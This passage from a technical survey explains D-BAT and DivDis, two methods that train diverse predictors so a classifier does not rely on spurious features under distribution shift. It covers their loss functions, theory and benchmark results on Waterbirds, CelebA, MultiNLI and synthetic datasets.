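Without labels from the shifted domain, nobody can measure how often the first predictor, h₁, is wrong there. Pagliardini and colleagues bound this error instead, using the assumption that some predictor h* is optimal in both domains. If "optimal" means free of errors, h* gives the true label for every shifted input, so the error of h₁ is the share of shifted inputs on which it disagrees with h*. But h* also fits the training data. The error therefore cannot exceed the largest disagreement between h₁ and any predictor that fits the training data:

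$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h_{\text{ood}})\;\le\;\max_{h_2\in\mathcal{H}_t^{\star}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h_2)$$

Here h_ood is the true labelling, H*ₜ is the set of predictors that are optimal on the training data, and L_ood is the average disagreement on shifted inputs. Computing the right-hand side requires no labels from the shifted domain. Domain adaptation theory uses a similar quantity, called discrepancy, which takes the maximum over all predictors. Restricting the maximum to predictors that fit the training data can only tighten the bound.

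Suppose the unlabelled set has 100 photographs, 50 with the familiar pairings and 50 of cows on sand or camels on grass. The background classifier and the animal classifier disagree on the second 50, so if they are the only candidates, the background classifier's error is at most 50%. But a flexible network could memorise the training photographs and disagree with the background classifier on all 100 new ones, which would raise the bound to 100%. The bound is informative only if something limits the candidates, and in D-BAT the only limit is the network's tendency to learn simple functions.

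The predictor that attains the maximum is also worth keeping. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing predictors is right. If h₁ and h₂ disagree on the whole unlabelled set and h₁ is right on 20% of it, h₂ is right on the other 80%. But if h₁ is right on 90%, h₂ is right on only 10%. So h₂ is useful in case h₁ fails, but it shouldn't automatically replace h₁.

Searching for the exact maximum is impractical. Pagliardini and colleagues instead minimise a smooth measure of agreement, A, and replace the strict requirement to fit the training data with the ordinary training loss:

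$$h_2=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\mathcal{L}_t(h,h_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h)$$

The first term is the loss on the labelled training data, and α sets the weight of disagreement on the unlabelled set.

### The agreement loss

For two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two predictors assign to class 1 on an unlabelled input. The agreement loss on that input is

$$\mathcal{A}=-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

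The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn independently from each predictor's probabilities. If both predictors give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the probability that the labels differ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is −log 0.18 = 1.71. The table gives the loss for other combinations.

| Second predictor's probability of class 1 | Loss if the first gives 0.5 | Loss if the first gives 0.9 | Loss if the first gives 0.99 |
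|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

When the first predictor gives each class a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second predictor outputs, so it has no effect on the second predictor's training. The more confident the first predictor is, the higher the loss when the second agrees with it. If the first predictor gives class 1 a probability of 1, the loss becomes −log(1 − p₂), which grows without limit as p₂ approaches 1.

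The loss uses only the predictors' outputs, so it avoids the second derivatives that gradient penalties need. It is also a sum over individual inputs, so it works on small batches. Lee and colleagues instead use the mutual information between the two predictors' answers.

### Training one predictor at a time

The procedure for two predictors has four steps.

1. Train h₁ on the labelled data in the ordinary way and fix its weights.
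2. Start h₂ from new random weights.
3. At each training step, draw a labelled example and an unlabelled input. Compute the ordinary loss of h₂ on the first and its agreement with h₁ on the second.
4. Update h₂ to reduce the ordinary loss plus α times the agreement loss.

For a larger set, each new predictor trains against all the earlier ones, and the agreement loss averages over them.

The bound suggests a symmetrical version, in which both predictors train together to disagree with each other. Pagliardini and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, but that training was unstable and could lose the ordinary solution. On a two-dimensional toy problem, sequential training produced the simplest boundary, a vertical line, and then a more complex one. Simultaneous training missed the vertical line and produced two boundaries of intermediate complexity. Since nobody knows in advance which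 feature is spurious, the simplest predictor may be the right one, and sequential training always keeps it.

Sequential training failed on the four-block collages because new predictors read different parts of the same digit. D-BAT penalises this because such predictors still give the same answers, which keeps their agreement loss high.

The weight α needs careful tuning, and the experiments used values from 1 to 10⁻⁶. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for this range. Large networks need a smaller weight because they can more easily disagree on the unlabelled set without learning another feature. A small weight is also better when the unlabelled inputs resemble the training data, because the first predictor is probably right on many of them and a large weight would force the second to make errors.

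### More than two classes

With more than two classes, D-BAT sorts them into two groups for each comparison. One group is the class that one of the predictors ranks first, and the other is all the remaining classes. Suppose the first predictor gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cow, 0.15 for camel and 0.05 for horse, and the second gives cow 0.1. If the classes are grouped by the first predictor's answer, the loss is −log(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.30. It doesn't depend on how the second predictor divides the remaining 0.9 between camel and horse. Grouping by the second predictor's answer worked equally well in the experiments and takes less computation for larger sets.

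In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) call this version unsuitable because it does not correspond to counting disagreements and is non-convex in the network's raw scores, which makes it harder to optimise. They propose a convex replacement. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found that, with more than two classes, a predictor can minimise this replacement loss perfectly and still fail to maximise the intended quantity, which is disagreement on shifted inputs minus disagreement on training inputs. They propose the loss −log(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability that the new predictor gives to the class it should avoid. This loss does not have the same fault when the loss on the training data is the usual cross-entropy.

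D-BAT's loss takes exactly this form when the first predictor is certain and its answer defines the groups. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee, but they prove failure only for two other losses. Their experiments are about error bounds and detecting harmful shifts, so it is still unclear whether a better loss would make D-BAT's predictors more accurate.

### Why the second predictor can learn another feature

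Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in the smallest possible case, where each input has two binary features, colour C and shape S. In training, both features always equal the label Y, so only two of the four combinations occur, each half of the time. The first predictor uses colour alone. The unlabelled set contains the other two combinations in equal numbers.

| Colour | Shape | Where it occurs | First predictor | What the second predictor must answer |
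|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Training, label 0 | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| 1 | 1 | Training, label 1 | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
| 1 | 0 | Unlabelled set | 1 | 0, to disagree |
| 0 | 1 | Unlabelled set | 0 | 1, to disagree |

On the last two rows, the average agreement loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(Y{=}0\mid C{=}1,S{=}0)-\log P_2(Y{=}1\mid C{=}0,S{=}1)\big]$$

It reaches its minimum of zero when both probabilities are 1. The second predictor's answer then equals the shape in all four rows and no longer depends on colour.

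The proof works only if the unlabelled set contains both new combinations. If it contained only inputs with colour 1 and shape 0, the second predictor could give either answer for colour 0 and shape 1. It could use shape, or it could answer 1 only when colour and shape are both 1. The second rule also fits the training data and disagrees with the first predictor on every unlabelled input, but it still depends on colour. If the set contained no new combinations, every disagreement would contradict a training label.

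Real images leave the second network much more freedom than the four-row example does, because a network can give almost any answers on unfamiliar photographs. D-BAT therefore still depends on simplicity bias to lead the second network to a simple rule that satisfies both terms. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the second predictors were indeed the kind of function that the chosen network learns easily. The intended feature must therefore be among the simplest left after the one the first network uses.

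### Results with two predictors

Pagliardini and colleagues compared D-BAT with ordinary training on three artificial datasets with complete correlation. In Colored-MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. MNIST/Fashion and MNIST/CIFAR are the dominoes from the first section, with clothing or vehicles below the digit. They also used Waterbirds, Camelyon17 (where accuracy rose as well) and Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles. On Office-Home they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs.

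The unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution as the test data in one set of experiments and from a different distribution in the other. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the better of two predictors.

| Dataset | ERM, first setting | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | ERM, second setting | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
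| MNIST/Fashion | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| MNIST/CIFAR | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

On the three artificial datasets, ordinary networks scored close to chance, so they relied almost entirely on the colour or the digit. One extra predictor was enough to change this. Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes cannot help here. Just Train Twice, for example, gives extra weight to the training examples that the first network gets wrong, but the first network gets none wrong when the correlation is complete.

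The second setting is harder. For Colored-MNIST, Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test data and used them, randomly coloured, as the unlabelled set. The ERM score is higher because only five classes remained. For the dominoes, the lower half of each unlabelled picture showed a category that appears in neither the training nor the test data, such as a frog or a cat in place of a vehicle. D-BAT lost about six points on clothing and 15 on vehicles, where it ended only eight points above chance. An unlabelled set can therefore help even when it doesn't contain the test classes, but the gain is much less certain.

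The gains on Waterbirds and Office-Home are small. On Waterbirds, averaging the two predictors' outputs gave 87.5% with D-BAT and 85.8% without it. These figures are average accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, averaging gave 52.7% with D-BAT and 52.0% without it. This 0.7-point gain is within the variation between runs, since the two ERM figures for that dataset differ by 1.3 points even though ERM ignores the unlabelled set.

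The results on all five datasets also depended on labels from the shifted domain, because Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better predictor in each pair by its accuracy on validation images from that domain. On Waterbirds, the same images, without their labels, served as the unlabelled set. The figures therefore show how accurate the better predictor was, but they do not show that a user without such labels could identify it.

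### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

An ordinary network often gives confident answers on inputs unlike anything in its training set. If two predictors disagree on such an input, with one giving class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, their average is 0.5, which correctly indicates that the training data do not determine the answer. Averaging independently trained networks can have the same effect, but only on inputs where they happen to differ.

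Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. They blended the two digits pixel by pixel, as t times an image of a 1 plus (1 − t) times an image of a 0, for t from −1 to 2. Only t = 0 and t = 1 give real digits. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and largest when both classes are equally likely. Pairs of ordinary networks were uncertain near the boundary between the two digits but confident where t was below 0 or above 1. D-BAT pairs, trained with the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabelled set, were also uncertain in those outer regions. All the pairs classified real digits with about 99% accuracy. But entropy in the outer regions varied widely across the 20 runs, so one D-BAT pair may be confident on inputs where another is uncertain.

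The second experiment used sets of four networks trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as unlabelled data. The unfamiliar test images came from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 other categories. Averaged ordinary networks gave many of these images a probability above 0.9 for some class, and so did MC-Dropout, which averages repeated predictions from a network with random units switched off. Most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT, 92% for the ordinary networks and 90.4% for MC-Dropout. D-BAT had an advantage because only it trained on unlabelled photographs of unfamiliar objects.

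The bound behind D-BAT can also estimate the error of a predictor already in use. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second predictor, which they call a critic, to agree with the first on the training distribution and disagree with it on unlabelled test inputs. Let ε_S be the first predictor's measured error on the training distribution, and let d_S and d_T be the critic's rates of disagreement with it on the training and test distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error ε_T satisfies

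$$\epsilon_T\;\le\;\epsilon_S+(d_T-d_S)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of training and test inputs in the samples. Suppose the error on the training distribution is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the predictor on 2% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the test error is at most 36.4%.

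The guarantee holds only if the true labelling differs from the first predictor no more than the critic does, measured by d_T − d_S. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's features or scores, to keep the bound from becoming useless. They report that the bound held in almost every test. Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that, for small δ, the bound failed more often than δ allows, both with the original loss and with their own. *ODD* (2025) tightens the bound by treating separately the region where training and test inputs overlap. A critic's disagreement is rarely justified in that region, because the first predictor is usually right there.

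*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains on remote-sensing images and uses blurred training images instead of an unlabelled set. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred during training. Several heads on a shared network learn the correct labels for the sharp images, and the loss is lower when they give different answers for the blurred ones. Blur is easy to recognise, so the heads could learn to disagree on blurred images without learning to disagree on other unfamiliar images.

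### When the second predictor only reverses the first

Pagliardini and colleagues name a similar failure as a limitation of D-BAT. It occurs when telling the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose the training photographs all show daylight scenes and the unlabelled ones all show night scenes. The second network can copy the first network's background-based answers on daylight scenes and reverse them on night scenes. It then fits every training label and disagrees on every unlabelled photograph, which minimizes both terms of the objective. But it has learned nothing about animals, so it makes the same mistake as the first network when shown a cow on sand in daylight.

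The theorem cannot rule this out. With only two binary features, a rule that copies colour on the familiar combinations and reverses it on the new ones gives the same four answers as a rule that uses shape. The two rules give different answers only when the input contains some further cue, such as the lighting.

Reversal may explain part of the drop on MNIST/CIFAR. Telling a frog from a car is probably easier than telling a car from a truck, so the second network could reverse its answer whenever the lower picture shows neither vehicle. On the test pictures, which all contain a car or a truck, it would answer from the digit alone and score 50%, not far below the observed 58.0%. This explanation is untested, and D-BAT still reached 89.0% on clothing with a similar unlabelled set.

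Reversal can also spread to the training data. Benoit and colleagues analysed a case in which half of the unlabelled inputs resemble the training inputs. They proved that if both predictors give only probabilities of 0 or 1, the second becomes the exact opposite of the first everywhere, because agreement on even one unlabelled input makes the loss infinite. With intermediate probabilities, the outcome depends on α. In the colour-and-shape example, if the unlabelled set contains all four combinations equally often, the second predictor gives the correct training label a probability of 1/(1 + α/2). At α = 1 this is 0.67, and the predictor uses shape. Above α = 2 the probability falls below one half, and the predictor reverses colour everywhere. Checking training accuracy reveals this kind of reversal.

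Neither high training accuracy nor a high rate of disagreement helps detect the day-and-night kind of failure, because the objective rewards both. A practitioner can train a separate classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled ones. If it is almost always right, the shortcut is available, although the second predictor may not be using it. The rate of disagreement is useful when one knows roughly what the unlabelled set contains. If animals and backgrounds are paired at random, an animal classifier and a background classifier disagree on about half of the photographs, so a rate near 100% suggests that the second predictor is just reversing the first one's answers. But if the set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two classifiers should disagree on every photograph.

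A more direct check changes one feature and leaves the rest of the input looking like training data. Pagliardini and colleagues did this with their two-digit dominoes, randomising the upper digit and scoring each predictor on the lower one. The first predictor did badly, while the second remained accurate. If the second had only learned to reverse the first one's answers on inputs unlike the training data, it would have failed too, because the altered pictures still resemble the training set. For photographs that can't be edited this way, a few new daylight pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass can be used instead. These don't need labels, because the check is only whether the two predictors ever disagree on them.

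## Training several heads together to give independent predictions

D-BAT's loss can reward a useless second predictor that merely reverses the first one's answers. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues train predictors to be independent, so that knowing one predictor's answer on an unlabelled photograph does not help to predict the other's. They presented this method, DivDis (*Diversify and Disambiguate*), at ICLR 2023, where D-BAT also appeared.

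DivDis trains all its predictors at once, as N heads on a shared network. The shared part turns a photograph into a list of features, and each head turns those features into a probability for every class. Most of the experiments used two heads. After training, a few labels from the shifted domain, usually 16, determine which head to keep.

### The three losses

Each training step uses one batch of labelled examples and one batch of unlabelled inputs, and minimises

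$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

where i and j number the heads and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled data,

$$C_i=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_i(y\mid x)\big]$$

where p_i(y | x) is the probability that head i gives to the correct label. Without this term, nothing would connect the heads to the task. One head could respond to brightness and the other to the presence of trees, and their answers could be perfectly independent.

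The second term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled set:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, while p_i(a) and p_j(b) are how often each head predicts those labels overall. If the heads' predictions are independent, p(a, b) equals p_i(a) times p_j(b), so every logarithm is zero and the loss is zero. Without this loss term, simplicity bias would lead both heads to use the same feature.

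The third term compares a head's label frequencies on the unlabelled set with a chosen prior p(y):

$$R_i=\sum_{a}p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

This term is necessary because a head that predicts "cow" for every unlabelled photograph has zero mutual information with any other head. With a prior of one half for each class, the penalty for such a head is ln 2 (about 0.69). The usual prior is the label distribution of the training set, which is reasonable if the shifted domain has similar proportions. The prior does not need to be precise. On Waterbirds, a prior of 0.1 for one class still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

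Lee and colleagues call this third term optional, and their results support this. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and from 71.5% to 67.6% on a language task, but the scores without it varied by four or five points between runs. On two tasks with photographs of faces, removing it made almost no difference.

### Mutual information on four groups

Suppose the unlabelled set contains the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers.

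| Photograph (25% each) | Animal head | Background head | Opposite of the background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

The animal head and the background head give each of the four possible pairs of predictions on a quarter of the photographs. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, so the product of the two heads' individual frequencies is also a quarter for every pair, and the mutual information is 4 × ¼ × ln 1 = 0.

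The background head and its opposite give only two pairs of answers, each on half of the photographs. Their mutual information is 2 × ½ × ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. Two identical heads give the same value. Independence rules out both copying and reversal, because in either case one head's answer determines the other's.

On this set, the loss even restricts the second head to one solution. The background head predicts "cow" for half of the photographs, so any head independent of it must agree with it on exactly half. The training labels already force agreement on cows on grass and camels on sand, which make up half of the set. The second head must therefore disagree on every cow on sand and every camel on grass, which makes it the animal head.

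Uncertain answers don't avoid the loss either, because the program estimates p(a, b) from the heads' probabilities, not their top-ranked classes. If both heads were certain on the familiar pairs and gave each class a probability of 0.5 on the others, the mutual information would still be 0.13.

The argument assumes that the network treats an unlabelled cow on grass like a labelled one. If the labelled photographs were all taken by day and the unlabelled ones at night, the second head could use the background by day and whether there are trees by night. If trees are equally common on grass and sand, and appear in half of the photographs, this head satisfies all three losses without learning anything about animals. Independence prevents a head from reversing all its answers on the unlabelled set, but the head could still learn a separate rule for that set.

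### The quadrant task

Lee and colleagues first tested DivDis on points in a square centred on the origin. The training set has one class in the upper-left quadrant and the other in the lower-right, so a vertical, horizontal or diagonal boundary separates them perfectly. The unlabelled set covers all four quadrants. The true boundary is vertical, but an ordinary network learns roughly the diagonal, which would classify 75% of the square correctly.

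With two heads, the cross-entropy fell and the mutual information rose for about the first 100 steps, and both heads resembled the ordinary solution. Then the mutual information also fell and the heads separated, one towards the horizontal boundary and the other towards the vertical one. The second head was much more accurate than the ordinary network. The heads still found both boundaries when noise along the horizontal axis made the true boundary harder to learn.

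Another run used 20 heads, each a linear classifier. Together their boundaries covered the whole range of lines that fit the training data, including the diagonal. DivDis did not find 20 independent features, however. Every line that separates the two training quadrants passes through the origin, and among these lines only the horizontal and vertical ones are independent of each other on the square. The mutual information therefore cannot reach zero for every pair of heads, so the loss can only spread the heads out.

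In a version with three input dimensions, independently trained models each used a roughly equal mixture of the three inputs, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one input each.

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for this kind of task. In their test, the first predictor has the horizontal boundary, and the unlabelled points come only from the two quadrants missing from the training set. Minimising mutual information selects the diagonal boundary, while maximising disagreement selects the correct vertical one. To show why, the table lists the mutual information between the horizontal predictor and each candidate.

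| Second boundary | Unlabelled points in all four quadrants | Unlabelled points only in the two unfamiliar quadrants |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.13 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 | 0.69 |

The criticism is correct for the set in the last column, but not for Lee and colleagues' original task, where the unlabelled set covers all four quadrants. Which loss is better therefore depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the unlabelled set.

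### Results with complete correlation

On the dominoes that pair a digit with a vehicle, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the vehicle after training on pairs in which the two were completely correlated. Three other methods did no better than chance (50%): ERM, Just Train Twice (JTT) and Group DRO, which uses group labels to give extra weight to the group with the highest loss. The gap between the methods closed as Lee and colleagues made the training pairs more like the test pairs. Heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced each head showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, even on a training picture that both heads gave the same label.

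For a harder test, they used Waterbirds-CC and removed the minority groups from two more benchmarks, CelebA and MultiNLI, in the same way. CelebA contains over 200,000 celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. They made four tasks from it, each with a different pair of attributes. MultiNLI is a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can use those words as a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

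| Task | Label | Spurious feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Kind of bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | "Attractive" | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
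| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

JTT scored 26.5% on Waterbirds-CC and 40.5% on MultiNLI-CC. The table omits JTT because the appendix of Lee and colleagues gives conflicting JTT scores for the first two CelebA tasks. On MultiNLI-CC, JTT and DivDis had almost the same average accuracy, 80.0% and 79.9%, so an evaluation based only on average accuracy would not show the 31-point difference in their worst-group accuracy.

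These comparisons reflect the value of the extra data as well as the method. DivDis had an unlabelled set in which the spurious feature no longer predicted every label, while the other methods trained only on the biased examples. Lee and colleagues call the comparison naive and say they expected the other methods to fail.

DivDis did worse than both ERM and Group DRO on CelebA-CC-3. Its average accuracy was also lower, at 80.6% against 87.0% for ERM. ERM's worst-group score of 71.9% suggests that an ordinary network already relied mostly on the hair. If so, there was no shortcut to avoid, and training the heads to give independent predictions could only make them less accurate.

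The chest X-rays contain a naturally occurring spurious feature, the presence of a drain. Lee and colleagues trained two heads to detect a collapsed lung and measured the area under the ROC curve separately for patients with and without a drain. For patients without a drain, ERM scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737. For patients with a drain, ERM scored 0.904 and DivDis scored 0.902. The scores differ as one would expect if the DivDis head relies less on the drain, but the gain is small. The unlabelled set also contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain. Building such a set requires someone to identify the drains, and in many applications nobody knows what the spurious feature is.

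### Two heads against methods that use many

On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with other sets of two predictors.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The better of two independently trained networks, chosen with target labels | 36.0% |
| Two predictors with the gradient penalty of 2021 | 33.4% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

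In the second row, using labels to choose between two ordinary networks gained only about one point, so the labels used to choose a head don't explain the result. The gain must come from how DivDis trains its heads, including its use of unlabelled photographs.

The third row is weak evidence against gradient penalties because it uses only two predictors. The 2021 method was designed for many more, and used 64 on photographs and up to 96 on the collages. Its penalty also used no unlabelled data, so it had no information about birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. The comparison is still fair for someone who can train only two predictors.

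Teney and colleagues make the reverse criticism of DivDis and D-BAT, which learn only two models. They say that neither method would do well on the collages, where four features predict the label, and argue from their own experiments that real photographs contain many more than two predictive features.

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues test this on the collages. The four blocks were paired at random in the unlabelled set. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best predictor for each block, and the last column gives the average.

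| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 69.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 73.5 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 networks, published in 2021 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, re-implemented | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
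| Gradient penalty, 16 networks with shared weights | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 62.8 |

The criticism is therefore partly right. DivDis can use more than two heads, and four heads did about as well as eight separate networks with the gradient penalty, with about an eighth as many parameters (3,496 against 27,152). But the four heads did not recover all four features, since their best score on the vehicles was only 3.4 points above chance. The re-implementation of the gradient penalty with 16 networks did better on average, even though DivDis had extra information from the unlabelled collages.

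The scores of the two-head version suggest that its heads mixed features. One head must have produced the 98.1% on the digit, so the other probably produced both the 66.5% on the house numbers and the 62.5% on the clothing. The loss allows this because heads can be independent without each using a single feature. For example, suppose there are three features that each equal 0 or 1, and a head answers 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. This head fits completely correlated training data, where the features are all 0 or all 1. On randomly paired inputs it is independent of each feature, but it predicts none of them better than chance. Simplicity bias makes a network unlikely to learn this rule, but less extreme mixtures remain possible.

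Lee and colleagues then doubled the width and height of the collages. DivDis with four heads scored about the same as before. In their implementation of the gradient penalty, the networks learned only the digit, whether there were eight or 16 of them. They attribute this to the penalty's sensitivity to the number of input dimensions. They tested the plain penalty, not Teney and colleagues' version that keeps gradients on the data manifold.

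### Tuning without group labels

Methods for distribution shift often have settings that practitioners can choose well only if they have group labels, such as the background of every bird in a validation set. DivDis has two main settings, λ₁ and λ₂. Lee and colleagues trained it on the original Waterbirds data with values of λ₁ from 1 to 1,000 and λ₂ from 0.1 to 100. They compared its results with published JTT results on Waterbirds and on the standard CelebA task, in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under two ways of choosing the settings.

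| Dataset | Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CelebA | DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Without group labels, DivDis does better than JTT on both datasets. Removing the labels lowered its score on Waterbirds by less than five points and JTT's by 24. With group labels, JTT does better, slightly on Waterbirds and by 26 points on CelebA. The original training sets contain the minority groups, so JTT can give extra weight to the examples that its first network gets wrong. DivDis uses those examples only as part of the ordinary loss, so its 55.0% on CelebA is low, though it stays the same without group labels.

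Choosing settings by average accuracy in this table still requires labels from the shifted domain, though not group labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that held-out training data are enough for this choice, because accuracy on those data rose and fell with worst-group accuracy across the settings they tried.

This seems to contradict the earlier point that held-out training data cannot distinguish the animal classifier from the background classifier. Both can be true if the worst settings lowered accuracy everywhere, which held-out data can reveal. This could happen, for example, if a large λ₁ outweighed the training labels. The original Waterbirds data also include 240 birds on the "wrong" background, so ordinary accuracy depends slightly on the intended feature. When the correlation is complete, held-out training data can identify settings that prevent the heads from fitting the labels,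 but not settings so weak that both heads learn the background.

The same value of λ₁ worked for many tasks. Lee and colleagues used 10 for the quadrants, the dominoes, the X-rays, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, though MultiNLI-CC needed 1,000. For D-BAT, the best weight ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1.

### Training together or one after another

Besides using a different loss, DivDis updates both heads at every step, while D-BAT fixes its first network before training the second. Pagliardini and colleagues found simultaneous training unstable with the D-BAT loss, but the DivDis heads separated on most of the tasks above. This may be because mutual information between two-class predictions cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while D-BAT's loss grows without limit as two predictors that agree become more confident.

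To study the losses separately from the order of training, Benoit and colleagues built DivDis-Seq, which keeps the mutual-information loss but trains predictors one after another. On a quadrant task like the one above, with unlabelled points spread equally over all four quadrants, DivDis and DivDis-Seq both found the correct vertical boundary. Finding a second feature therefore doesn't require sequential training, at least when the unlabelled set is balanced. With other mixtures, the two versions gave different solutions.

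Sequential training always keeps the ordinary solution, whereas the DivDis loss can move both heads away from it. That may have happened on CelebA-CC-3. One could test this by running DivDis-Seq on the same task and checking whether its first predictor matches ERM's 71.9%.

DivDis needs much less computation than D-BAT because its heads share one network. Lee and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one. Extra heads add almost no time or memory. In D-BAT, each network after the first also processes two batches per step. If every network trains for the same number of steps, training two D-BAT networks takes at least three times as much computation as ordinary training, and training five takes at least nine times as much. The difference matters less when two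 predictors are enough, and Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more.

When heads share a network, they all depend on the same features, so if the network discards the animal's shape, no head can use it. The same objection applied to frozen encoders, but here the network keeps learning while the heads separate, and the mutual-information loss encourages it to retain a second feature. This worked on the collages, where DivDis found several blocks with a shared network, while the gradient penalty with shared weights found only the digit. Copying one feature into separate channels satisfies the gradient penalty but not the DivDis loss, because heads that read those channels would still give the same answers. Separate networks, as in D-BAT, protect against losing a feature more directly.

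The losses also differ in how much data they need in each batch. D-BAT's loss works on small batches. Mutual information depends on how often each pair of answers occurs, and Pagliardini and colleagues object that estimating it properly requires all or most of the unlabelled set. Lee and colleagues estimate it from one batch at a time. With two classes there are only four possible pairs, so a batch of 64 photographs gives a usable estimate of their frequencies. The objection is stronger for a dataset such as Office-Home, whose 65 classes give 4,225 possible pairs.

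## Choosing the unlabelled data, the network and the number of predictors

With two balanced classes, D-BAT pushes predictors to disagree on every unlabelled input, and DivDis on about half. Each target suits only some unlabelled sets. Benoit and colleagues (ICLR 2024) tested both methods while varying the unlabelled set, the network or the number of predictors. They assume that someone can always pick the best predictor in a set, so they test whether training finds a good predictor, but not whether a user could recognise it.

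### The spurious ratio

Benoit and colleagues describe an unlabelled set D by its spurious ratio:

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^{\star}(x)\big]$$

Here h is the spurious predictor and h* is the true labelling, so r is the spurious predictor's accuracy on D. For the background classifier, r is 1 on a training set where animal and background are completely correlated, 0 on a set that contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0.5 on a set that pairs animals and backgrounds at random.

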